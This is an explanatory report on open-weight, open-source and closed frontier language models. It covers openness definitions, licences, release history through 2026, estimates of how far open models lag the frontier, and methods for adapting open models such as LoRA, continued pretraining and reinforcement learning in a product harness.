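# Open and proprietary frontier AI models: from building on open weights to in-house training, and the consequences for governance

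## What do "open-source", "open-weight" and "proprietary" mean?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. A training program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word or word-piece with what came next, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this a very large number of times. Anyone with the finished weights, a fairly short program to run them and enough hardware can use the model and train it further without its developer's involvement. The hardware can be a serious obstacle. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models.

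A model is proprietary, or closed, if its developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access. A model is open-weight if anyone can download the weights, whatever else the developer holds back. It is open-source in the strict sense only if the developer also publishes the code and enough about the training data for outsiders to study and rebuild the model, which far fewer developers do. All three kinds can include frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Companies often use "open source" for any model that can be downloaded, a practice that *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) describes as "openwashing". The label also matters legally, because some laws exempt open-source models from duties that apply to other models.

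### What each stage of training produces

It is easiest to see how developers make a model when they have published nearly everything, as the non-profit research institute Ai2 did for the family of models documented in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The team first cleaned web pages, scientific papers, code and other text into a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then drew from it a training mix of about 6 trillion. At this stage alone, a developer can publish or keep private the pool, the mix, and the code that turned one into the other.

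In pretraining, the model learns to predict that text. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then went through two much shorter stages of the same kind, one heavy on mathematics, code and question-answering, and the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one. Ai2 gave the base model worked examples to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

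The whole training run for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end chips, including roughly 47 days for the base model. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, excluding most of the research needed to develop the training recipe.

During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate points, and the developers choose many settings. The finished weights include no record of the settings or of how the checkpoints were used, but developers can publish these details. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of models with up to 375 billion weights, reports that the smallest model was trained for 600,000 steps of 8,388,608 tokens each, about 5 trillion tokens in all. For the largest, the developers averaged four checkpoints from the end of pretraining and started the next stage from that average.

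Deployment comes last. A developer who hosts a model can add filters and hidden instructions, and can record what people do with it. The developer could publish these too, but White and colleagues point out that developers seldom release the human feedback they gather from chatbots, and few disclose whether they alter users' prompts or the model's outputs.

### Release as a scale

Because developers can release some parts of a model without the others, the word "released" is imprecise. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels. Only the developer can use a fully closed system, such as Google's image generator Imagen when it was announced, and the public may not even know that such a system exists. The second level is staged release. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, putting out four sizes over nine months and studying possible harms in between.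 The third, hosted access, gives users little more than a web page or a chat window. Outsiders can do more at the fourth level, an API, which lets their own software call the model. Sometimes they can also train the model further, but the developer can still log, limit or cut off their use. The fifth level is downloadable weights, and the sixth is full release with data, code and documentation, which is how the research collective EleutherAI released its model GPT-J.

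Staged release fits slightly awkwardly on this scale because it is a schedule, which can stop at any level of access. A developer can also restrict hosted, API or downloadable access to approved people, although Solaiman warns that this is unreliable for downloads because researchers share the files. The biggest change comes between API and downloadable access, when control over use passes to whoever holds the files. Across the whole scale, giving outsiders more access helps them audit and study a system but leaves its developer less able to address misuse.

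### Two tests of openness

A scale does not settle who may use the word "open". Two organisations with long histories in software have tried to.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, with or without changes. To make those freedoms real, the developer must supply three things on approved terms:

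- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code for processing the data, training the model and running it;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three classes and 17 components. For Class III, the lowest, a developer must release the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short documents describing the model and its data. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, along with the evaluation data. Class I adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper. A restrictive licence on any required component disqualifies a model from a class, except for the raw training data, which may come under any licence or none.

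So the two tests can give different results for the same model. Well-documented weights under an open licence, with no training code, reach Class III but don't meet the Initiative's definition. A model that a hospital trained partly on patient records could meet the definition with a thorough description of those records, yet it could never reach Class I. BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built in public, shows how much a model's classification can depend on its licence. Solaiman counts it as fully open, but White and colleagues call it only "source-available" because its licence restricts use. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists it among models that would probably pass if their terms changed.

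### Must the training data be public?

The most contested part of the definition was its treatment of data. The Open Source Initiative sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that they can legally pass on. They must list public data and data that others can obtain, including for a fee, and say where to find both. They must describe in detail any data that they cannot share, such as medical records.

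This position rests on a legal argument and a practical one. The law often allows developers to train on material but not to redistribute it, and the rules differ between countries, so requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open-source AI to a small niche. On the practical side, the Initiative's volunteers judged that people who want to change a model need the code for training and data processing more than they need the data.

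The definition drew objections that it was too lenient and that it was too strict. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source offices, quote the Free Software Foundation's view that a system built on withheld medical data is "nonfree", though using it might be excusable. The same slides quote Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, who did not yet know whether all training sets should have to be public and expected a good answer to take at least a decade. Critics who found the definition too strict noted that developers had made thousands of variants of Meta's Llama without needing the training code or the data-processing code. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, worried that a monolithic definition would give developers less reason to release their best models.

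The Llama point is a good one about modifying a model but a much weaker one about studying it. Ettinger and colleagues note that researchers often test reinforcement-learning methods on open-weight models whose earlier training data they cannot see. If that data contained the test questions, scores can rise even when the rewards are meaningless, making the method look better than it is. Even a careful description of the data will rarely reveal whether it included a particular question. The critics therefore seem right that this kind of research needs the data itself, although the Initiative's exception for medical records still looks hard to avoid.

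### Three releases compared

Set against each other, Olmo 3, Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude show how much the middle category leaves out.

| Component | Olmo 3 (open-source) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Claude (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Yes, from every stage | No | No |
| Training data | Yes, pools and final mixes | No | No |
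| Training and data-processing code | Yes | No | No |
| Technical report | Yes | Yes | At Anthropic's discretion |
| Terms | Apache 2.0 licence | Moonshot's own licence, with conditions for large businesses | Terms of service |

A Claude customer can send text and read the replies. Someone with K3's files can also look inside the model, retrain it and run it offline, but has only Moonshot's account of how it was made. With Olmo 3, a researcher can trace part of the model's reasoning to documents in its training data. Storing all this material takes a lot of space. Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, was raising the institute's storage to nearly two petabytes, more than a thousand times the size of K3's weights.

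K3 is typical of prominent releases. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This finding covers only well-known models. Olmo 3 publishes its data, and an earlier OLMo was one of five models that passed when the Initiative's volunteers tested their definition. Still, when a news story calls a model "open-source", it probably means that the weights can be downloaded.

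### What the licences allow

Weights usually come with a licence, but even a generous licence does not make up for missing components. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report had the kind of licence the Initiative approves, but they do not necessarily meet its definition of open-source AI.

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let people do almost anything, including sell products, so long as they keep the legal notices. Lawyers wrote these licences for software, and it is uncertain how well they fit weights. White and colleagues argue that weights are data and belong under a data licence. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) points out that no settled law says copyright covers weights. If it does not, licences that depend on copyright would have no legal basis. The Linux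 Foundation wrote a permissive licence specifically for models, OpenMDW, and Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative in August (*For Approval*, 2026). The lawyer Pamela Chestek objected to its termination terms in *For Approval*, replying that a user could lose an entire business for failing to do something impossible.

Conditional licences are free for most users but set different terms for those above a certain size. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. K2.5, on which the coding tool Cursor later built, had the same clause. Under the K3 licence, a business that hosts models for others must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months.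 The blog Interconnected called that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. According to Willison, seven providers were offering K3 on the day its weights were released, so the clause evidently did not keep hosts away. The French company Mistral's licence for its coding model Devstral 2 gives no rights to companies with monthly revenue above $20 million.

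Use-restricted licences limit what users of any size may do with a model. Examples include the OpenRAIL family, to which BLOOM's licence belongs, and the Llama 2 licence. Some developers also forbid anyone to train other models on their model's outputs. Even a sensible restriction conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose, and neither the Open Source Initiative nor the Linux Foundation's framework counts such a licence as open.

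### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer can change a licence for the next version, or stop publishing altogether, but cannot get back weights that people have already downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defining feature of open-weight releases, since a developer can still open a closed model later. This view has some credibility because the document comes jointly from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the open-weight GLM models.

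When the developer of a hosted model finds a dangerous flaw, it can change the model for everyone at once or switch it off. But anyone who has downloaded a model's weights has a complete working copy that runs without contact with the developer. The developer can take down the original page and publish a corrected version, but the fix reaches only those who choose to install it, and by then other people may have altered the model and shared their own versions. Ending the licence would change what holders may lawfully do but would not delete their copies.

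Developers can easily release the weights of a closed model later, and they often do. OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 and published it nine months later. Moonshot offered K3 only through its own service from 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Weights can also leak before the developer plans to release them. Solaiman records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked twelve days after its hosted release, while Stability AI was still working through a staged plan. Meta published Llama but has kept its later Muse Spark model closed, which does not affect the copies of Llama that people had already downloaded.

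## How did open-weight models develop, and how close are they to the frontier?

Until 2019, researchers who built a language model usually published its weights along with the paper, as Google did with BERT in 2018. The models earned little money on their own, and other researchers could build on them far more easily with the weights. OpenAI broke with this practice in February 2019, when it began a staged release of GPT-2, holding back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a replica of that version, so withholding the original any longer would have achieved little. OpenAI released it in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

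OpenAI announced GPT-3 in June 2020 without publishing its weights, and sold access through an API. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few customers could run such a large model themselves, and a hosted service made it easier to stop misuse. The first reason probably mattered most in the long run. OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm the year before, and customers would have had no reason to pay for a model they could download and run elsewhere.

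OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3's weights private led others to build open equivalents. EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed in the summer of 2020, published GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, in 2021 and a 20-billion-weight model in 2022, but never had the computing power to match GPT-3's 175 billion. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT, which was as large as GPT-3. Meta published the engineers' logbook of the training run but gave the largest version only to researchers who applied. BLOOM, a model of similar size that volunteers trained on a French public supercomputer, followed in July. Both teams wanted scientists to be able to examine a large model, and BLOOM's organisers also wanted to cover languages that companies had neglected. Neither model was close to the frontier for long, if it ever was, because OpenAI had by then trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, while OPT and BLOOM resembled the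 base model from two years earlier.

### Llama, Mistral and Qwen

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers for non-commercial work. Meta had trained it on far more text than OpenAI used for GPT-3, and the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most of the tests Meta reported. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but within weeks hobbyists were running LLaMA on laptops.

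Meta responded in July by publishing Llama 2 for anyone to download and use commercially, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask permission. This restricted Meta's largest rivals but almost no start-ups. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later explained that Meta did not sell access to models, so giving them away cost it little revenue. He added that if developers everywhere improved Llama, Meta would not have to depend on a competitor's platform.

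Llama 2 was still far behind the frontier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls it the first open model to approach the frontier, but compares it with GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than GPT-4, which had already come out in March. The largest Llama 2 scores 113 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, while the first GPT-4 scores 126.

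The French start-up Mistral had a different reason to publish weights. It was little known in 2023, and free weights advertised it to developers and investors. That September it posted a bare download link to a 7-billion-weight model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In December it did the same with a larger model, Mixtral, and raised $415 million, according to *Neuron Makers*. The Chinese company Alibaba began publishing its Qwen models the same year. Alibaba rents out computers, and developers who build on Qwen may well become customers. The first Qwen licences restricted use, but Alibaba released many later models on freer terms.

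### DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o1 was much better than earlier models at mathematics and code, but OpenAI did not explain its training in detail. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model of similar ability, under a permissive licence, with a paper describing how it trained the model. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether frontier models needed so many chips.

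R1 may have mattered more as a demonstration than as a product. Cloutier and colleagues argue that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", which is surely an exaggeration, but not a large one. But R1 changed what other developers thought they should publish. Within two weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

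In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in two sizes. The release carried little commercial risk, because the larger model was weaker than both GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and kept closed, and an open-weight Qwen model that Alibaba had published in July. Epoch AI gives the larger gpt-oss model a score of 141, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and 146 for the Qwen model.

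### Meta closes its best model, then opens it

Meta was moving in the opposite direction. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* contrasts two of Zuckerberg's letters. In 2024 he predicted that Llama models would soon be "the most advanced in the industry". In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Between the two letters, Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers, and started spending heavily on a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

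The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without its weights. It scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.AI had released the day before. Meta now had a model it could plausibly sell, which it had never really had with Llama, and had paid a great deal for it. Safety and commercial arguments both favoured withholding the weights, so it is hard to tell from the outside how much each influenced the decision.

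The policy lasted about four months. On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights, under an Apache 2.0 licence. Mozilla was almost certainly referring to Meta when it wrote, in the September edition of its report on open-source AI, that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the six weeks after the report's first draft. *Muse Glimmer* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, begins with the words "Meta returns to open weights". Artificial Analysis gave Glimmer 35 points on its main index, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous open-weight release, and 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, which was then still closed.

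Meta also promised that day to open Muse Spark 1.2, and released it on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion for each token. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Unlike Glimmer, it comes with Meta's own licence, which limits commercial use. By then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept it closed for security and performance reasons. Meta's present policy is therefore fairly close to OpenAI's in August 2025, except that the model Meta released had been its flagship only weeks before.

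Zuckerberg explained the reversal in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that safety depends on a balance of power, giving the example of a superintelligent lawyer, which would make courts less fair if only one person had one but fairer if everyone did. The argument is less convincing where attack is easier than defence, and he conceded that biological risks call for "additional humility". Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes the essay as part of a media campaign in which Zuckerberg urged Washington to remove hurdles for American open models, and suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, summarises a report that Meta was trying to win developers back from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

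### Kimi, GLM and Amazon Ergo

Those Chinese models had largely replaced Llama. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025 and improved it several times before releasing K3 a year later and K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Z.AI released GLM-5 in February 2026 and reached GLM-5.3 by August. Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 and K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks (those in which a model works through many steps using tools) that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models, and its customers may be unusually willing to switch between them, so the overall market probably looks different.

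American cloud companies could host these models, but some customers wanted an American one. Amazon cited that demand when it released Ergo on 1 December 2026 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Amazon's chief technology officer had said in July that companies were moving to cheaper open models to control costs (Nolan, 2026, *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs*). Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and is the first open-weight model Amazon developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

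Anyone can download Ergo for free, but the fastest way to run it is on Amazon's own hardware, so Amazon also has something to sell alongside the model. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a preview version on Amazon's newest chips produces 2,200 tokens per second, more than five times as many as Amazon's standard service.

### Why companies publish weights, and why they stop

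A company that doesn't depend on models for its main income can afford to give them away. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published by Nvidia. eTrade for all, a UN-led initiative on digital trade, notes that most of the companies that favour open weights earn their main income from something other than models, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on them. Nvidia can sell chips whichever model succeeds, and cheap models increase demand for chips and cloud services. They also limit what a rival can charge. Siegler, a technology commentator, suspects that Microsoft does not want OpenAI and Anthropic to dominate the market, even though it owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

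Mistral, Moonshot and Z.AI all sell access to their models, so income from other products cannot explain why they release the weights. Releasing weights attracts users whom they would otherwise have to win through paid marketing, and customers who start with a free download may later pay for hosting or support. It also helps with recruitment, because many researchers want other people to see and use their work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that openness helped the company attract talent.

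National policy gives companies another reason to release open weights, or at least a useful argument for doing so. Chinese policy has encouraged open release, and American companies now present their open models as the answer to China's. Microsoft (2026) linked open weights to "American sovereignty and prosperity", while conceding that developers lose control of weights once they release them. The national argument also suits companies that want lighter regulation. It is strongest when customers care where a model comes from, as Amazon says its customers do.

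The reasons to stop publishing weights are mostly financial. Mozilla estimated in July that open models handled about a third of real-world AI use but took only 4% of the revenue. A developer that has spent billions on a model may not want other companies to host it for less, and the temptation to withhold the weights grows as the model improves. Alibaba has published many Qwen models, but Epoch AI's data list Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Moonshot and Mistral have kept publishing but added revenue limits to their licences. *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares open-weight models to generic medicines, which keep down the price of branded ones, and warns that a few companies could charge far more if open releases stopped. Meta's return to open weights and Amazon's entry have made that less likely for now, though Meta has changed its policy twice in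 eighteen months and could do so again.

### Measuring the lag

The price pressure depends on how good the open-weight models are. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score on a benchmark or index and an open-weight model matching it. The lag is the number of days from the date a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model to the date the open-weight model's weights became public.

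Raschka (2026) made this calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026, using an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. No open-weight model had beaten K3.1 Pro by 3 December, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Comparing two estimates therefore requires knowing whether each measures the lag at release or the current lag, which grows every day until a better open-weight model appears.

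The last column below follows from Raschka's lags and the dates on which the weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release | Closed models had reached its score by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | 13 May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 12 September 2024 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | 23 April 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 1 September 2026 |
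| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | 9 June 2026 |

These five releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was almost as close to the frontier in 2024 as K3.1 Pro was in 2026, and Ergo, the newest, was the furthest behind. Each date in the last column is the day of a single launch, such as OpenAI's preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The closed frontier rises in steps, so a difference of a few points can change the lag by months. Ergo scored 323, only 14 points below K3.1 Pro, but the closed model it matched, Claude Fable 5, was 84 days older. The lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service eleven days before it published the weights, and counting from then would cut K3's lag to 84 days.

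A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the best closed model is, because the same lag means a larger difference in ability when closed models are improving faster. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro.

### Three estimates

Epoch AI averages over time instead of looking at single releases. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The test is fairly generous, since an open-weight model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. Requiring its actual score to be higher would raise the average gap to six months. Kimi K2.6 shows how much the choice of test can matter. It scored 151.6 in April, above GPT-5's 150.0 but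 below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the margins of error for K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap almost entirely.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023, so by its measure the lag has grown slightly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags in some specialised areas, including about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months in cyber capability.

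Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used data from the evaluator METR, which times how long skilled people need for tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, that length was about 12 hours. Mozilla calculated that closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as contemporary open-weight models do. It also reported that the length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in roughly eleven months, but Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and there are good reasons to be wary of such projections.

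Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and compare models only on tests from the same era, most of which they ran themselves. They found that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. This is consistent with Epoch's finding that the lag has been steady or growing, because the first closed model of an era is a fixed target and the frontier keeps advancing. Open-weight developers could match the first reasoning model faster than they matched the first chatbot and still be four months behind the latest release.

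### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag between open-weight models and the frontier depends heavily on the benchmark. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, plotted the lag on Artificial Analysis' main index and drew a line through the points, which reached zero on 3 December. He then did the same with all 18 measures available from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. Most of the apparent progress came from coding, where the lag had fallen from fifteen months to one or two, while on most other tests it had grown. On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

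The way an index combines its tests also affects the result. When the best models all approach full marks on a test, a simple average makes them look closer together than they are. Epoch AI's index partly avoids this by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's capability together. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* plots the lag with Epoch's index, in response to a Twitter graph that used Artificial Analysis' index. The two graphs differ noticeably, and the lag in the Twitter graph drops sharply at the end.

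Developers can also train a model on tasks similar to those in well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so Epoch AI thinks their developers do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks and by four to six months on nine public ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the analysis had only about 110 data points across all 17 benchmarks, but the larger lag on private benchmarks agrees with Epoch's observation.

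More recently, Amazon (2026) tested Ergo and competing models on public benchmarks and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training data. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
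| Terminal-Bench 4.0, public | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, public | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| AI SWE, Amazon's own | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's own | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, K3.1 Pro beats all three closed models, but on Amazon's private software tasks it trails them by at least 20 points. Amazon designed those tasks and sells Ergo, so Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro there deserves some suspicion. But Amazon had little reason to make its own model look worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so the large gap between K3.1 Pro and the closed models is more believable. Tuning probably doesn't fully explain that gap, because it is just as wide on Terminal-Bench Science, which is public. Open-weight models seem to have nearly caught up on familiar coding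 tasks but to be much further behind on very long or unfamiliar ones, a difference that a single figure of three or four months does not show.

All these estimates compare publicly available models. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, and Raschka notes that these developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, so the gap between the companies could be larger or smaller than the published lag, but the gap between the best downloadable model and the best model in existence can only be larger.

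## How do developers build a product on someone else's open model?

A company that wants its own AI model can download an open-weight one and adapt it. Methods range from leaving the weights unchanged to changing nearly all of them, which can cost tens of millions of dollars. Companies generally start with the cheapest methods and move to more expensive ones when the cheap ones stop helping.

### Prompting and retrieval

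A developer can prompt the model by writing instructions that its software places before each user's request. Prompting needs no training, and the developer can change the instructions in minutes, but the model has to process them again with every request, and some things are hard to put into words. Cursor, which makes coding software, gives its models tools for searching and editing files. Federico Cassano, who led research on its Composer 2 model, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the behavior of some of those tools is very hard to describe succinctly.

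In retrieval, software searches the company's files for passages related to the request and adds them to the prompt. This works well for information that changes often, since someone only has to update the file. But the search may miss the right passage, and the model may not use the passage properly even when the search finds it.

C3 AI, a business software company, had the second kind of trouble. Its programmers use a proprietary "Type System" that does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of C3's internal coding test, according to Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*. Frontier models that worked in several steps with tools passed about 60%, but took roughly two minutes per answer. C3 gave these figures when explaining why it trains its own models, so it had some reason to choose a test on which the alternatives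 did badly.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. A model's weights sit mostly in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and learns a correction to it:

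W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling number that the developer chooses. The rank, r, is small. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A and B together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The developer can store A and B as a small separate file, or add the correction to W so that the finished model runs no slower than the original.

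The low rank also limits what the correction can do. The correction is often enough to teach a format, a tone or a narrow task, but it is less suited to adding a large body of new knowledge. Though small, it affects every input, including those unrelated to the training examples. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, tried relatively simple LoRA fine-tuning early on. Lorica reports that the models got better at the target tasks and worse at other things. The company noticed because it also tested abilities it was not trying to improve.

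### Continued pretraining

Thomson Reuters then picked a Qwen model using its own tests and continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text. During continued pretraining, the model goes back to predicting the next token, usually with all its weights free to change, and can learn far more about a subject than it could from a few thousand examples. Developers usually include some general text, because a model trained only on contracts for long enough will lose some of its other skills.

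The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, told Lorica that the whole two-year effort cost roughly $40 million, including people and infrastructure, so the run was about 1% of the total. About 30 scientists and engineers did the core work, and they could consult more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. The model handles only 5 to 10% of the work that CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, sends to AI models. CoCounsel uses it mainly to review large sets of documents, such as the contracts in a merger. Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones handle the rest.

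A basic weakness of continued pretraining is that predicting text does not teach a model which text is right. Cassano said that at this stage a model learns to write code but not to tell correct code from incorrect code. The training also applies to only one base model, so when a better one comes out, the company must either keep the old one or repeat the training. C3 has now repeated its process over five generations of models.

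### Reinforcement learning inside the product

Reinforcement learning can teach a model the difference between correct and incorrect work, provided that someone can score its attempts. A product company can run this training inside a copy of its own product. At Cursor, each attempt is a simulated session in which the model reads files, edits code and runs commands, perhaps over fifty turns, with the same tools as in customers' sessions. The software that supplies those tools and carries out the model's commands is called a harness.

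*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes the method in detail. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is the reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25. If all four earn 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The method therefore requires a base model that already succeeds some of the time.

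A widely used version of this method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor's researchers left that step out because it exaggerates trivial differences when all the attempts are about equally good. With two attempts, for example, rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 would produce advantages of 1 and −1, exactly as rewards of 1 and 0 would.

Cursor's reward includes correctness but also subtracts a penalty for effort, C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1−q)], where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 2, it becomes x/(1 + x), so the first unit of effort adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds only about 0.01. This discourages unnecessary effort on easy requests without penalizing long work on hard ones too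 heavily.

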